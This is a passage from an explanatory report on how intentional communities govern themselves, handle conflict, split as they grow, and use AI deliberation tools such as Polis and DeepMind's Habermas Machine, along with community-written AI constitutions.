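Every principle was more common among the successful groups, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the eighth. The widest gaps were for proportionate benefits and for monitors who answer to the users. Having a say in changing the rules also went with success, but less consistently, since six of the 26 successful groups lacked it and seven of the 23 failed groups had it.

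Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as strongly as studies that set out to test them, which eases the worry that researchers found the principles because they admired her. The harsher criticism came mostly from nine theoretical papers.

The direction of cause is less certain. In a study of 95 community forests in India, Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with a guard were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. Other principles could also be results of a community's circumstances rather than causes of them, and a prosperous group may find it easier to afford monitors and hold meetings.

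The samples are also small, because many case descriptions didn't mention every principle. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) had teams of three recode 69 of the cases. Only 27 had complete information, and because the new coding differed from the earlier coding, they called for better guidelines. Their successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, compared with 4.3 for the failures. They argue that the presence or absence of a single principle explains very little, and that groups succeed through combinations of principles. Which combination works depends on the resource. Clear membership matters more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring matters more for those that don't, such as forests. It was important everywhere that rules suited local conditions and that benefits were proportional to contributions.

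Baggio and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success, under which a case had to be free of serious conflict and distrust as well as environmental decline. This definition seems sensible, but it makes part of the result almost automatic, since a group with good ways of resolving conflict is more likely to count as free of conflict.

In an intentional community, these principles should transfer best to the things members share physically, such as land, kitchens and work. Labour quotas, for instance, tie benefits to contributions. The principles are a less certain guide for a group trying to settle its values. A researcher can count the fish in a lagoon, and users who disagree about everything else still want there to be fish next year. A community that can't decide whether it exists to serve God or to protect the land has nothing comparable to count, its members may disagree about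 what a good outcome would be, and one member's convictions don't use up another's.

The third principle, that people affected by the rules should be able to change them, is the most relevant to values. Cox and colleagues discuss critics who accept this principle but warn that it may exist only on paper. In Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, residents belonged to an assembly that was supposed to govern the shared pasture, but the assembly didn't work as a place to make decisions, and the management of the pasture failed. This is another version of Freeman's problem. Asking when members last changed the result of a meeting is a much better way to find out whether they have a say than asking whether they may attend.

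### What happens when the founder goes?

Many communities begin with one person whom the others trust more than any procedure. The sociologist Max Weber called this charismatic authority and observed that it is unstable because it belongs to a person and not to an office. A community that wants to outlast its founder has to transfer the founder's authority to an office.

Oneida failed to transfer authority from its founder to his successor. John Humphrey Noyes founded the community in 1848, and for almost thirty years members accepted his decisions, even about who could sleep with whom, because they believed God had inspired him. In 1877 he handed leadership to his son Theodore, a Yale-trained doctor who had lost his faith and tried to run Oneida more like a business. Members who had obeyed the father as a prophet saw no reason to obey an unbelieving son, and by early 1878 his father had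 taken back control.

By then Noyes's own authority had suffered. A faction under James Towner, a lawyer who had joined a few years earlier, demanded a greater say, and members quarrelled over Noyes's control of the sexual initiation of young women. Outside clergymen were campaigning against the community's marriage system. In June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada, fearing arrest. The members gave up group marriage that August, and at the start of 1881 they divided the property into shares in a company.

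The handover wasn't the only cause, since many younger members wanted ordinary marriages and prosecution was a real threat. But Oneida had no accepted way of choosing a leader except Noyes's word, so when he chose badly, members could turn only to him for a remedy.

The Shakers outlasted their founder, Ann Lee, who died in 1784, only ten years after she reached America. Her successors, chiefly Joseph Meacham and Lucy Wright, organised scattered believers into villages under male and female elders, with a central ministry that appointed new leaders as old ones died. Hutterite colonies can also replace their leaders without finding another prophet. When a colony needs a new minister, the men nominate candidates, and those with enough votes go into a draw. Members regard the result as God's choice, which makes it easier for the losers to accept. The new minister then serves a trial period of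 several years before ordination. Freeman also thought that choosing people by lot was useful for some jobs, though for different reasons. The Hutterite procedure has lasted for centuries, but it gives women no vote, so a durable way of choosing leaders is not necessarily fair.

A founder may also refuse to leave. In the 1980s, Roth worked for an environmental project in Oregon whose brilliant leader drove away nearly everyone who disagreed with him. The board eventually dismissed him, but he ignored the eviction notice and stayed behind a locked gate with two supporters for almost a year, until a court case settled the dispute. If the board had lacked the legal power to remove him, the project would probably have ended with him and his two supporters.

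At Songaia, a community near Seattle, two charismatic early leaders, Stan Crow and Fred Lanphear, died within a few months of each other in 2009 and 2010. Both had spent years encouraging younger members to take charge, and Helen Gabel, who has lived there for 14 years, writes in *Communities* that others were ready to carry on. The next handover is proving harder. Some older members spent their careers in engineering or project management, and younger members have less time and money. Songaia has started to pay its garden steward, and the resident who looks after the septic system has recruited two apprentices, but there are still few successors for those who maintain the buildings and manage the finances.

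## How do communities handle conflict, and when do they split?

Sosis and Bressler also recorded why their 83 nineteenth-century communes ended. Internal disputes appear as a cause 48 times and economic failure 43 times, each more than twice as often as any other cause. These add up to more than 83, so some communes must have had both problems. Religious communes were less likely than secular ones to end in a dispute, but the number of costly requirements did not predict whether a commune ended this way. This fits poorly with signalling theory, because if strict rules keep out people who don't intend to work, strict communes should have less to quarrel about.

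Money and quarrels are often hard to separate. At New Harmony, Robert Owen covered the losses from a private fund. GEO's *Why Intentional Communities Fail* describes the members' shock when he published the accounts and they learned that they had never supported themselves. A historian could count New Harmony's end under either cause. The counts also have no comparison group. Lasting communities quarrel too, as Cherry Hill did about its cats, so the communes that ended in a dispute may not have had more disputes than the others and may just have been worse at settling them.

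### Mutual criticism at Oneida

In Oneida's mutual criticism, a member listened while others described his or her faults. John Humphrey Noyes had learned the practice as a student at Andover seminary, in a society of future missionaries. Members could ask for a session, and the leaders could call one for someone whose conduct worried them.

The journalist Charles Nordhoff watched a session and described it in *The Communistic Societies of the United States* (1875). About fifteen people sat around a room with a young man he called Charles. Charles began by admitting to religious doubts, then the others took turns. One man thought success had spoiled him, and others found him haughty. Noyes spoke last. He said that Charles had become too attached to the woman expecting his child, and had agreed to keep away from her and let another man take his place.

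These sessions gave people a time and place to raise complaints that might otherwise have turned into gossip. They also helped the leadership discourage attachments like Charles's, which threatened group marriage. Synanon's Game shows how coercive such sessions can become.

The evidence that criticism kept Oneida together is testimony, some of it from a pamphlet the community published in 1876. Oneida lasted more than thirty years, but it used so many of the practices on Kanter's list that nobody can tell how much criticism contributed. Oneida's failure is more informative. Members did not put Noyes through criticism, so when they divided over his conduct in the late 1870s, their usual way of handling conflict was no help.

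### Admonition and exclusion among the Hutterites

Hutterites deal with a quarrel in steps, much as the Gospel of Matthew advises. According to Peaceful Societies' *Hutterites*, someone with a complaint first speaks directly to the other person. If that fails, the preachers or other church members step in. In a serious case, the church membership summons the offender and gives him a chance to ask forgiveness. If he still doesn't repent, the members exclude him until he does. During that time he eats alone and may not shake hands with anyone.

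This is an example of graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's principles. Exclusion is a severe penalty in a colony because members do almost everything together, and eating alone three times a day reminds a man of what he did. Colonies rarely expel anyone, because Hutterites believe that a member who leaves faces eternal damnation.

People in authority also answer to the congregation. In The Western Producer's *Assigned roles give members sense of purpose*, a member of the Hutterite colony at Viking explains that the congregation can remove office-holders who fail in their duties. Oneida had no such rule for Noyes. Hutterites also try to prevent quarrels by making suggestions tentatively and not attaching them to particular people, so nobody loses face when the group rejects a suggestion.

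The drawback of this restraint is that members tend to suppress their feelings and avoid intimacy to keep the peace. Peaceful Societies lists depression, anxiety and alcoholism as problems in many colonies. Hutterite colonies have lasted, but it is hard to show that the steps prevent break-ups because all the colonies use much the same method, which leaves no comparison group. The best indirect evidence is that graduated sanctions were more common among the successful fisheries, forests and canals in Cox and colleagues' review.

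### Restorative circles at Auroville

Some residents of Auroville, an international town of about 3,000 people in southern India, use a method called Restorative Circles. Dominic Barter developed it in Rio de Janeiro in the 1990s. A facilitator first meets separately with the person who did the disputed act, the person it hurt most, and others it affected. The facilitator asks each what happened and whether they are willing to take part.

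They then meet in a circle. One person explains how they feel now about what happened, and a listener repeats it back until the speaker is satisfied that the listener has understood. When everyone has had a turn, they discuss what each of them was trying to achieve at the time. Finally, they agree on specific actions and dates. If one resident's drumming keeps a neighbour awake, for example, he might offer to stop at ten o'clock, and she might offer to tell him directly next time instead of complaining to others. Some weeks later the group meets again to check whether people kept their promises and whether doing so helped.

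Claims that such circles hold communities together rest mainly on the testimony of facilitators and participants. The evidence is stronger for a similar practice, the meetings that some courts and police forces arrange between offenders and victims. In 2013, Heather Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of these meetings. Offenders assigned to a meeting committed somewhat fewer crimes over the next two years than those who were not, and victims were more satisfied. But the review covered only cases where people had agreed to meet, so the results don't apply to those who would refuse.

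That limit is serious because people are most likely to refuse when the dispute is about who has the right to decide. In December 2021, bulldozers began clearing trees at Auroville for a ring road. Residents disagreed about the road, and soon about whether their own assembly or a board that the Indian government appoints was in charge. The dispute eventually reached India's Supreme Court. A circle could help two residents on opposite sides live as neighbours, but it couldn't give either body the authority to build or stop the road.

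### Expulsion at Lakeside

In the 1980s, Daniel Hofer of the Lakeside colony in Manitoba was making a hog feeder he believed he had invented. Another colony, Crystal Spring, held a patent on such a feeder and wanted him to stop, but he refused. In 1987 the members of Lakeside decided he should eat alone as punishment, and he refused that too. They took this to mean he had expelled himself, and the colony went to court to remove him from its land.

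In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in Hofer's favour because the colony had not given him proper notice. The court accepted that a colony may expel a member, but held that it must first tell him what it is considering, give him a chance to answer and judge him without bias. These seem good rules for any community. An expelled Hutterite can lose his home, work and friends, and the court had decided in 1970 that expelled members have no claim to the colony's property.

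Laboratory evidence suggests that the threat of expulsion can make people cooperate. In a 2005 experiment by Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman, players who could vote low contributors out of their group gave nearly all their money to the common fund. But those players could see exactly what everyone had contributed. In a quarrel over a patent or a creed, members may disagree about who is at fault, and the expulsion vote can become the main dispute. Expulsion may also make a community look peaceful because the people who disagreed have left.

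The evidence for all four methods lacks a comparison of survival between similar communities that do and don't use them. Communities in trouble have more reason to call a mediator, so unless the comparison allowed for this, mediation would look harmful, as forest guards did in the Indian villages.

### Do quarrels multiply as a group grows?

If every pair of members can quarrel, the number of possible quarrels grows much faster than the number of members. A group of *n* people contains

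*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and 150 people form 11,175. The larger group has three times as many people but about nine times as many pairs. If one pair in a thousand has a serious falling-out each year, the smaller group has about one to deal with and the larger has eleven.

Disputes may increase more slowly than the number of pairs, because people in a large group have little to do with most of the others. Dunbar (2022), in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, cites Richard Lee's observations of the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Serious disputes broke out every two or three weeks at large waterholes with 100 to 150 people, but only every three or four months at smaller waterholes with 30 to 50. At the midpoints of these ranges, the larger groups had about three times as many people, six times as many disputes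 and ten times as many pairs. Size may not be the only reason, since the large gatherings also brought together people who didn't usually live side by side.

Dunbar also compared rates of violent death in small societies. Among hunter-gatherers, the rate rose with the size of the living group. Among farmers in permanent villages it did not, which he attributes to institutions such as feasts, dances, men's clubs, recognised leaders and marriage rules. He argues that preventing disputes by making people feel they belong is better than punishing offenders afterwards. His analysis can't show whether he is right, because he deliberately left out punishment and formal dispute resolution. His main sample also covered only 25 societies and counted deaths in warfare as well as killings within the group.

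The archaeologist Gregory Johnson proposed in 1982 that the number of people matters less than the number of decision-makers. He thought groups begin to have trouble when more than about six parties have to agree. A party can be a household or a whole clan, as long as its members take a single position. If 150 people live in 30 households and each household sends one person to the meeting, there are 435 pairs of people at the meeting instead of 11,175. Thirty decision-makers are still far more than six, so the households might form five neighbourhoods and send one delegate from each to a council.

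In Hutterite colonies, the baptised married men vote on major questions, and a council of five to seven of them runs the colony from day to day. Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, reports that in the Amazon, Yanomama villages tend to split when they pass 200 people, while Kayapó villages, which have smaller groups nested inside larger ones, reach 600 or 800.

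### Are 50, 150 and 500 natural sizes?

Robin Dunbar is best known for arguing that a person can maintain only about 150 stable relationships. In 2018 he and Richard Sosis looked for natural community sizes among nineteenth-century American communes, Hutterite colonies and kibbutzim. Sizes near 50, 150 and 500 were unusually common, and communities of those sizes tended to last longer. Religious belief also seemed to help larger communities stay together. The same three numbers appear in Dunbar's work on hunter-gatherers and personal networks, but he and Sosis say they can't explain why these sizes should work better than others.

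The finding depends heavily on what counts as "near" one of the three numbers, because most communities are fairly close to at least one. Every size from 30 to 900 is more than half and less than double at least one of them. Size may also be a result of success rather than a cause. A commune that is doing well attracts members and a failing one loses them, which would link size to survival even if size had no effect.

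The theory behind the number 150 is weaker still. Dunbar plotted the size of primate groups against the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and extended the line to humans. *‘Dunbar’s number’ deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021) repeated the exercise with more data and several statistical methods. Its main estimates for humans ranged from 16 to 109, with 95% intervals reaching as low as 2 and as high as 520. Lindenfors and colleagues also point out that this method estimates an average group size, not an upper limit.

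De Ruiter, Weston and Lyon (2011) object in *Dunbar's Number* that brain size can't have such a dominant role because people also manage relationships through culture. For example, people can use kinship terms to work out how to treat a distant cousin before meeting them.

These criticisms undermine the brain-size explanation, but community sizes might still cluster around 150 for some other reason. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the Hutterites.

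### The Hutterite threshold

Alberti used 297 records of colony size, 96 from colonies that were about to split and 201 from colonies that had just done so. He took a split as the sign that conflict had reached a critical level, and fitted this formula for a colony of *n* people:

probability of critical conflict = 1 / (1 + e^(18.636 − 0.147*n*))

The formula gives 2% for a colony of 100 people, 50% for 127, 97% for 150 and 99% for 158.

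The formula separates colonies that are about to split from those that have just split, so it doesn't give the chance that a colony of a given size will split. The colonies averaged about 167 people when they split and roughly half that afterwards, because one colony had become two, and 127 is close to the midpoint between those averages. Only three of the 96 colonies had fewer than 127 members when they split, so most must have grown past the supposed threshold, often by 30 or 40 people, before dividing. To find the real risk at each size, which these data can't provide, a researcher would have to follow colonies year by year, including the years without a split.

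The records contain no information about quarrels either, so the study can't show that larger colonies had more of them. Alberti reports about 16 decision-makers per colony at a split and 8 afterwards, which would fit Johnson's theory fairly well. But he estimated these numbers by dividing the population by an average family size of 8.16, and doing that with the populations in his data gives about 20 and 10 instead. Either way, the number of decision-makers halves whenever the population does, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two matters.

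He also tested the formula on other societies. At Jiangzhai, a Neolithic village in China, people built large communal halls when the population was around 255, but not in an earlier phase with 105 people or a later one with 71. This fits the idea that large groups need institutions to hold them together. Another possible explanation is that 255 people had more labour for building halls.

### Why the best size can change

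Historical records from the Italian Alps also point to a community size near 150. Casari and Tagliapietra (2018), in *Group size in social-ecological systems*, studied communities in Trentino that managed forests and pastures in common. Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size because communities that grew too large split. In their summary for Atlas of Science, *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, they report a median of 140 people and a mean of 176, and say that communities tended to move towards about 150. Communities that lived mainly from forest were no larger or smaller than those that lived mainly from pasture.

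The figure of 150 is approximate. The documents record how many heads of household attended an assembly. Casari and Tagliapietra adjusted this number for absences and multiplied it by 4.5, their estimate of the average household size. An average of 3.5 people would give 117 instead of 150, and an average of 5.5 would give 183.

Their simple model of splitting is more useful than any single number. Suppose a community has a fixed cost *F*, which it must pay whatever its size, and a cost of coordination that grows with the square of its membership. One community of *n* people costs *F* + *n*². Two communities half the size cost 2*F* + 2(*n*/2)², or 2*F* + *n*²/2. Splitting saves money when

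*n*²/2 > *F*, which means *n* > √(2*F*)

If *F* is 11,250, a community does better by splitting once it has more than 150 people. If *F* rises to 20,000, the limit becomes 200. On this account, no natural size suits every community, because the limit rises when starting again elsewhere becomes harder and falls when working together becomes harder.

Recent changes among the Hutterites fit this reasoning. Peaceful Societies reports that colonies in Manitoba traditionally divided at 120 to 150 people, but that high land prices have pushed them into manufacturing, which lets them grow larger and divide less often. Pauly Kleinsasser, who manages the Springfield colony's cabinet business, thinks colonies can now reach 200 "if peace can be kept".

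### How a colony divides

Hutterite colonies divide when they run short of positions for younger men, a more practical reason than a limit on how many people a brain can keep track of. Peaceful Societies explains this using a 1996 book by John Hostetler and Gertrude Huntington. When a colony has 120 to 130 people, about 16 men over 30 hold all the major positions for life. The five or so men between 25 and 30 have no prospect of promotion. Fathers compete to place their sons, and factions begin to form. Dividing creates positions for the younger men because the second colony needs its own preacher, farm manager and other office-holders.

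Colonies divide about every 14 years. The whole colony spends several years finding land, paying for it and putting up buildings. A new colony needs at least 60 people, about half of them children under 15. It also needs around 15 working men and older boys, including up to five over 25 who can take on leadership positions.

When the new site is ready, the men divide the families into two groups, one under the preacher and the other under his assistant. They try to balance skills between the groups and respect people's preferences. Everyone packs, and then a draw decides which group moves.

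Until the draw takes place, no Hutterite family knows whether it will live in the old colony or the new one, so everyone has a reason to build the new houses well and divide the skilled workers fairly. The kibbutz founders were in a similar position when they agreed to share their incomes before knowing who would earn most. Hutterites regard the result of the draw as God's decision, as they do the choice of a minister.

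Unplanned splits usually look different. *Causes, Consequences, and Kin Bias of Human Group Fissions*, a review of ethnographic studies, finds that most human groups split mainly because of internal political conflict and secondarily because resources are scarce. Relatives tend to leave together, so the people in each new group are more closely related than those in the old one. That may make members of the new groups friendlier to each other, but it also divides the community along family lines. The Hutterites separate relatives too, but they plan the move together and can visit one another afterwards without having taken sides.

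### Why division can preserve a movement

A community that never divides depends on one farm, one set of leaders and one group of people getting along, while dividing spreads the risk. Suppose each colony has a one in four chance of failing before it is ready to divide, and otherwise becomes two. A single community that faced the same risk seven times without dividing would have a 13% chance of surviving.

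For a movement of dividing colonies, let *q* be the chance that a colony and all its descendants eventually die out. Either the colony fails at once, or it divides and both new lines die out, so

*q* = 1/4 + (3/4)*q*²

The relevant solution is *q* = 1/3. If a movement starts with three colonies, the chance that all three lines die out is 1/27, or about 4%. The movement is much more likely to survive, even though individual colonies are no safer than before.

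The Hutterites started with three colonies in North America. Tittel (2026), writing for South Dakota News Watch, dates their founding to between 1874 and 1877 and reports that only a third of the roughly 1,200 Hutterite immigrants chose communal life. Growth from three colonies to Miller's figure of about 500 in 2019 means the number doubled more than seven times, or about once every 19 years. Large families made this growth possible, and a movement with few children would have to recruit enough outsiders to fill each new colony.

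The calculation assumes that colonies fail independently, which isn't always true when they share leaders and a church. Big Think reports that disagreements in the early 1990s split the Schmiedeleut, one of the three Hutterite branches, into two groups. Much of the dispute concerned the branch's senior elder, Jacob Kleinsasser of Crystal Spring, the colony that held the hog-feeder patent. Colonies had to choose whether to accept his leadership, and some split internally and went to court over their property. Planned division protects a movement from a bad harvest or a feud in one colony, but protects it much less from a dispute over who should lead all the colonies.

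Splitting safely also depends on having enough people and money. If each half needs about 60 members, a community can't split safely until it has about 120. The median community in Bader and colleagues' sample had 15 members. If a community that size splits in half, seven or eight people have to find another house, and those who stay have to pay for the old one with half as many people contributing.

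## How do AI systems help a group find values it shares?

A community of 15 people can rarely split without serious harm, so it needs to find out where its members agree while they are still on good terms. Meetings are an imperfect way to do this because confident people talk most and others keep quiet to avoid an argument. Several kinds of software instead collect each member's views separately and look for agreement among them. Some only count votes on statements that members write. Others draft the statements, and the newest use an AI to deliberate in a member's place. Almost all the evidence on how well they work comes from people who took part online and didn't have to live together afterwards.

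### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is an open-source web application from 2012. Its developers explain how it works in Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), *Polis*. An organiser asks an open question, such as "How should we live with animals here?" Members answer in short statements, ideally with one opinion in each. The software shows them each other's statements one at a time, and they click agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but anyone who thinks a view is missing can add it for the others to vote on.

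Polis analyses only the votes, not the text of the statements. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to turn the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups.

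Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next, giving priority to those that have wide support, help to place people on the map, or are new. It favours new statements by multiplying the priority of a statement with *N* votes by (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))². The multiplier is 81 for a statement with no votes and 9 for one with ten, so the new statement is nine times as likely to appear next, other things equal. This helps members who submit a statement late, though people who have already voted won't see it unless they come back.

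To find common ground, Polis uses group-aware consensus, a scoring rule that favours statements with support in every opinion group, not only from the overall majority. For each group, it calculates

(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

This estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. Adding the 1 and the 2 makes the estimate one-half when nobody has voted and stops one or two early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together.

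Suppose there is one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total who agree | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Statement A has more votes, but statement B scores more than twice as high because 70% of each group supports it.

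This works a little like consensus decision-making, except that a group, rather than one person, has a near-veto. If all 80 people in the large group back a statement and all 20 in the small group reject it, the score is only 0.04. If just one of the 20 rejects it, the score is 0.90, so a lone objector can't cause a deadlock like the one over cats at Cherry Hill.

The rule is less stable in a small community. Suppose 15 people divide into groups of 12 and 3. A statement that everyone supports scores 0.74. If one of the 12 stops supporting it, the score falls to 0.69, but if one of the 3 does, it falls to 0.56. The score therefore depends heavily on which group the software puts a person in. Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, although they heard of a small Dungeons & Dragons group that used it successfully. The median community in Bader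 and colleagues' sample is well below that minimum.

### What Polis found in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, when the government was deciding how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. This and the seven-vote rule left 1,238 people and 98 statements.

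The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi service could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted fair rules and liability insurance for drivers. An ordinary poll might have asked only about their disagreements. Because participants wrote the statements themselves, they could keep trying until somebody described a problem in terms both sides accepted.

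The result was still only a list of popular statements, which people had to turn into a policy through later meetings and legislation. A Dutch civic association had trouble with this step. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told the anthropologist Janet Connor that the association gave up Polis after one trial because members could see no connection between the statements the software presented as consensus. In *Computing consensus* (2026), Connor argues that Polis turns consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern a computer finds in their votes, and she calls the results "illusions of consensus".

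The objection applies to any community that treats the list as a decision, though one association's experience is weak evidence and Polis's developers present its map as material for later decisions. Members could agree overwhelmingly that pets make the place feel like home and that residents should protect songbirds, and still have no rule about cats, which Polis leaves them to decide. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* points out that such a map can also show where people disagree, including along unfamiliar lines.

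Polis's developers have since experimented with using a language model to do more of this work. According to Connor, they gave Anthropic's model Claude the statements from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had it sort them into topics, summarise the agreement on each, and write new statements likely to win wide support. They imagined that participants would then vote on the new statements like any others.

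### How an AI mediator drafts a common statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, a language model that reads group members' views and drafts statements meant to win their joint support. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their account, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024) tested an AI system that drafts group statements, mostly on groups of five. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's written opinion. The software then used the predicted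 rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group.

The members then ranked the drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The models used these criticisms to produce revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, each member chose between the best original statement and the best revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

The simulated election is what makes the system look for compromise. Suppose five members of a community have written about cats, and the second model predicts these rankings:

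| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Always indoors | Indoors in nesting season | Free to roam |
| Two | Free to roam | Indoors in nesting season | Always indoors |
| One | Indoors in nesting season | Always indoors | Free to roam |

If the software counted only first choices, the seasonal rule would come last. But three of the five members prefer it to always keeping cats indoors, and three prefer it to letting them roam, so it beats each alternative in a direct comparison. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked-choice rule called the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that beats every other one this way if there is one, and has a procedure for choosing if there isn't. Under this rule, several nearly identical drafts don't split the vote.

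Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. They also discuss why it uses rankings. A 2022 predecessor used predicted ratings, and its researchers tried several ways of combining them. If five people would rate one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, the first has the higher average but the second is better for the least satisfied member. Choosing whether to favour the average or the least satisfied member is a value judgement that the group may not know anyone has made. People can also sway the result by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft, which is harder to do with rankings than with ratings.

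### What the 2024 study found

The study had 5,734 British participants across several experiments. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform and were not a representative sample. The model, Chinchilla, is now several generations old. A current model would probably write better statements, so the results are most useful as evidence about the procedure.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and chose one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism, so the machine did somewhat better than an amateur's first draft, though it needed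 only seconds. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

The round of criticism helped. In three sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether people simply prefer whatever comes after more effort, the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote criticisms, but only some of the new statements took them into account. Members ranked those statements higher.

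Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

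Another 372 people rated the opinions of others in their group without seeing any group statement, and they came no closer together. In the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, groups converged about as much as they did with the machine. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that groups converged because they had a good common statement to react to, whoever wrote it. A small community with a skilled and trusted writer may not need the machine.

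### Did the minority lose its voice?

A mediator that seeks wide approval could side with the majority. To check for this, the researchers used another language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Minorities averaged 29% of a group. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. A plausible reason is that people in the minority had more to criticise in the first version, so the revision moved towards them.

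This is encouraging, although the scale is rough. People's positions on it explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. The majority also grew more often than the minority, in roughly 30% of the rounds that began with a disagreement compared with 20% to 26%. A statement can therefore give a minority extra space while some of its members are changing their minds.

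In a repeat of the procedure, 200 people representative of the British population met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, including Brexit and the minimum wage. Different groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for instance, rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

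Shared movement like this could come from good arguments or from a slant in the machine's statements. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which groups moved, but the estimate pointed towards a link, and a small one remains possible. That possibility matters more for a community than for a one-off assembly, because a slant too small to notice in any one agreement could add up if the same mediator drafted every agreement for ten years.

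Members using the Habermas Machine write their own opinions, then rank and criticise draft statements, and the group can still reject the final one. The machine doesn't check facts, so members who are wrong about how many birds their cats kill may get a well-written statement that repeats the mistake. Members never answer one another directly, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss the chance to build relationships. This loss would be greater for neighbours than for strangers.

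### Writing principles for an AI to follow

A community that uses an AI mediator may also want a say in how the AI behaves. It can seek this through a community constitution, a written set of principles that a group adopts to guide its own conduct or that of an AI system. In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first revises its answers to fit such principles and learns from the revisions. An AI then judges further answers against the principles, and its judgements guide the rest of the training.

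Developers can also train a model on large numbers of human ratings, but then nobody can easily tell what values the ratings reflect as a whole. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that a constitution is better for governance because people can read, quote and dispute it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether members of the public could write a constitution, the set of written principles used to train a chatbot. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with high group-aware consensus, meaning strong support in both opinion groups, then merged similar ones and reworded them as training instructions. Proposals to put individual liberty ahead of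 collective welfare were left out because they didn't win enough support in both groups.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized objectivity and making the chatbot accessible to everyone more than Anthropic's did. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics.

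The experiment showed that a public process could produce a usable document, but Anthropic still decided what to do with it. Plurality states that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, took its constitution from this process. But according to Anthropic's own documentation, the company added only one principle, about respect for people with disabilities, to a constitution that otherwise stayed mostly the same. Beltoft and colleagues think any such process should state openly whether the public is giving advice or making a binding decision.

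A commune can't train its own model, but it can give an existing one a page of written instructions. For example, it could tell an AI mediator never to repeat what one member tells it about another. Members would have to agree on the instructions, notice when the model departs from them, and decide when to change them.

### Keeping disagreement in the text

Group-aware consensus produces a constitution by leaving out whatever divides people. Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping some of these disagreements in the constitution for a national AI model, using Denmark as their example. A deliberative body would label each provision "settled" if nobody has a serious objection, or "contested" if people still disagree in good faith after an informed discussion. It would label a provision "underdetermined" if it deliberately leaves the matter open until a particular case arises, for instance because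 the laws of two countries conflict.

A contested provision contains a main version and at least one minority version, all with equal standing. The same people draft every version, since a minority version could otherwise lose support because it was poorly written. To prevent overuse of the label, the disagreement must be about values and must divide groups of people rather than a few individuals. If Cherry Hill's members disagreed only about how many birds their cats killed, they could settle it by counting the birds. A disagreement about whether residents may keep animals that hunt could qualify as contested. The written record would also show whether the same group kept ending up in the minority, which could be a sign that others had captured the process.

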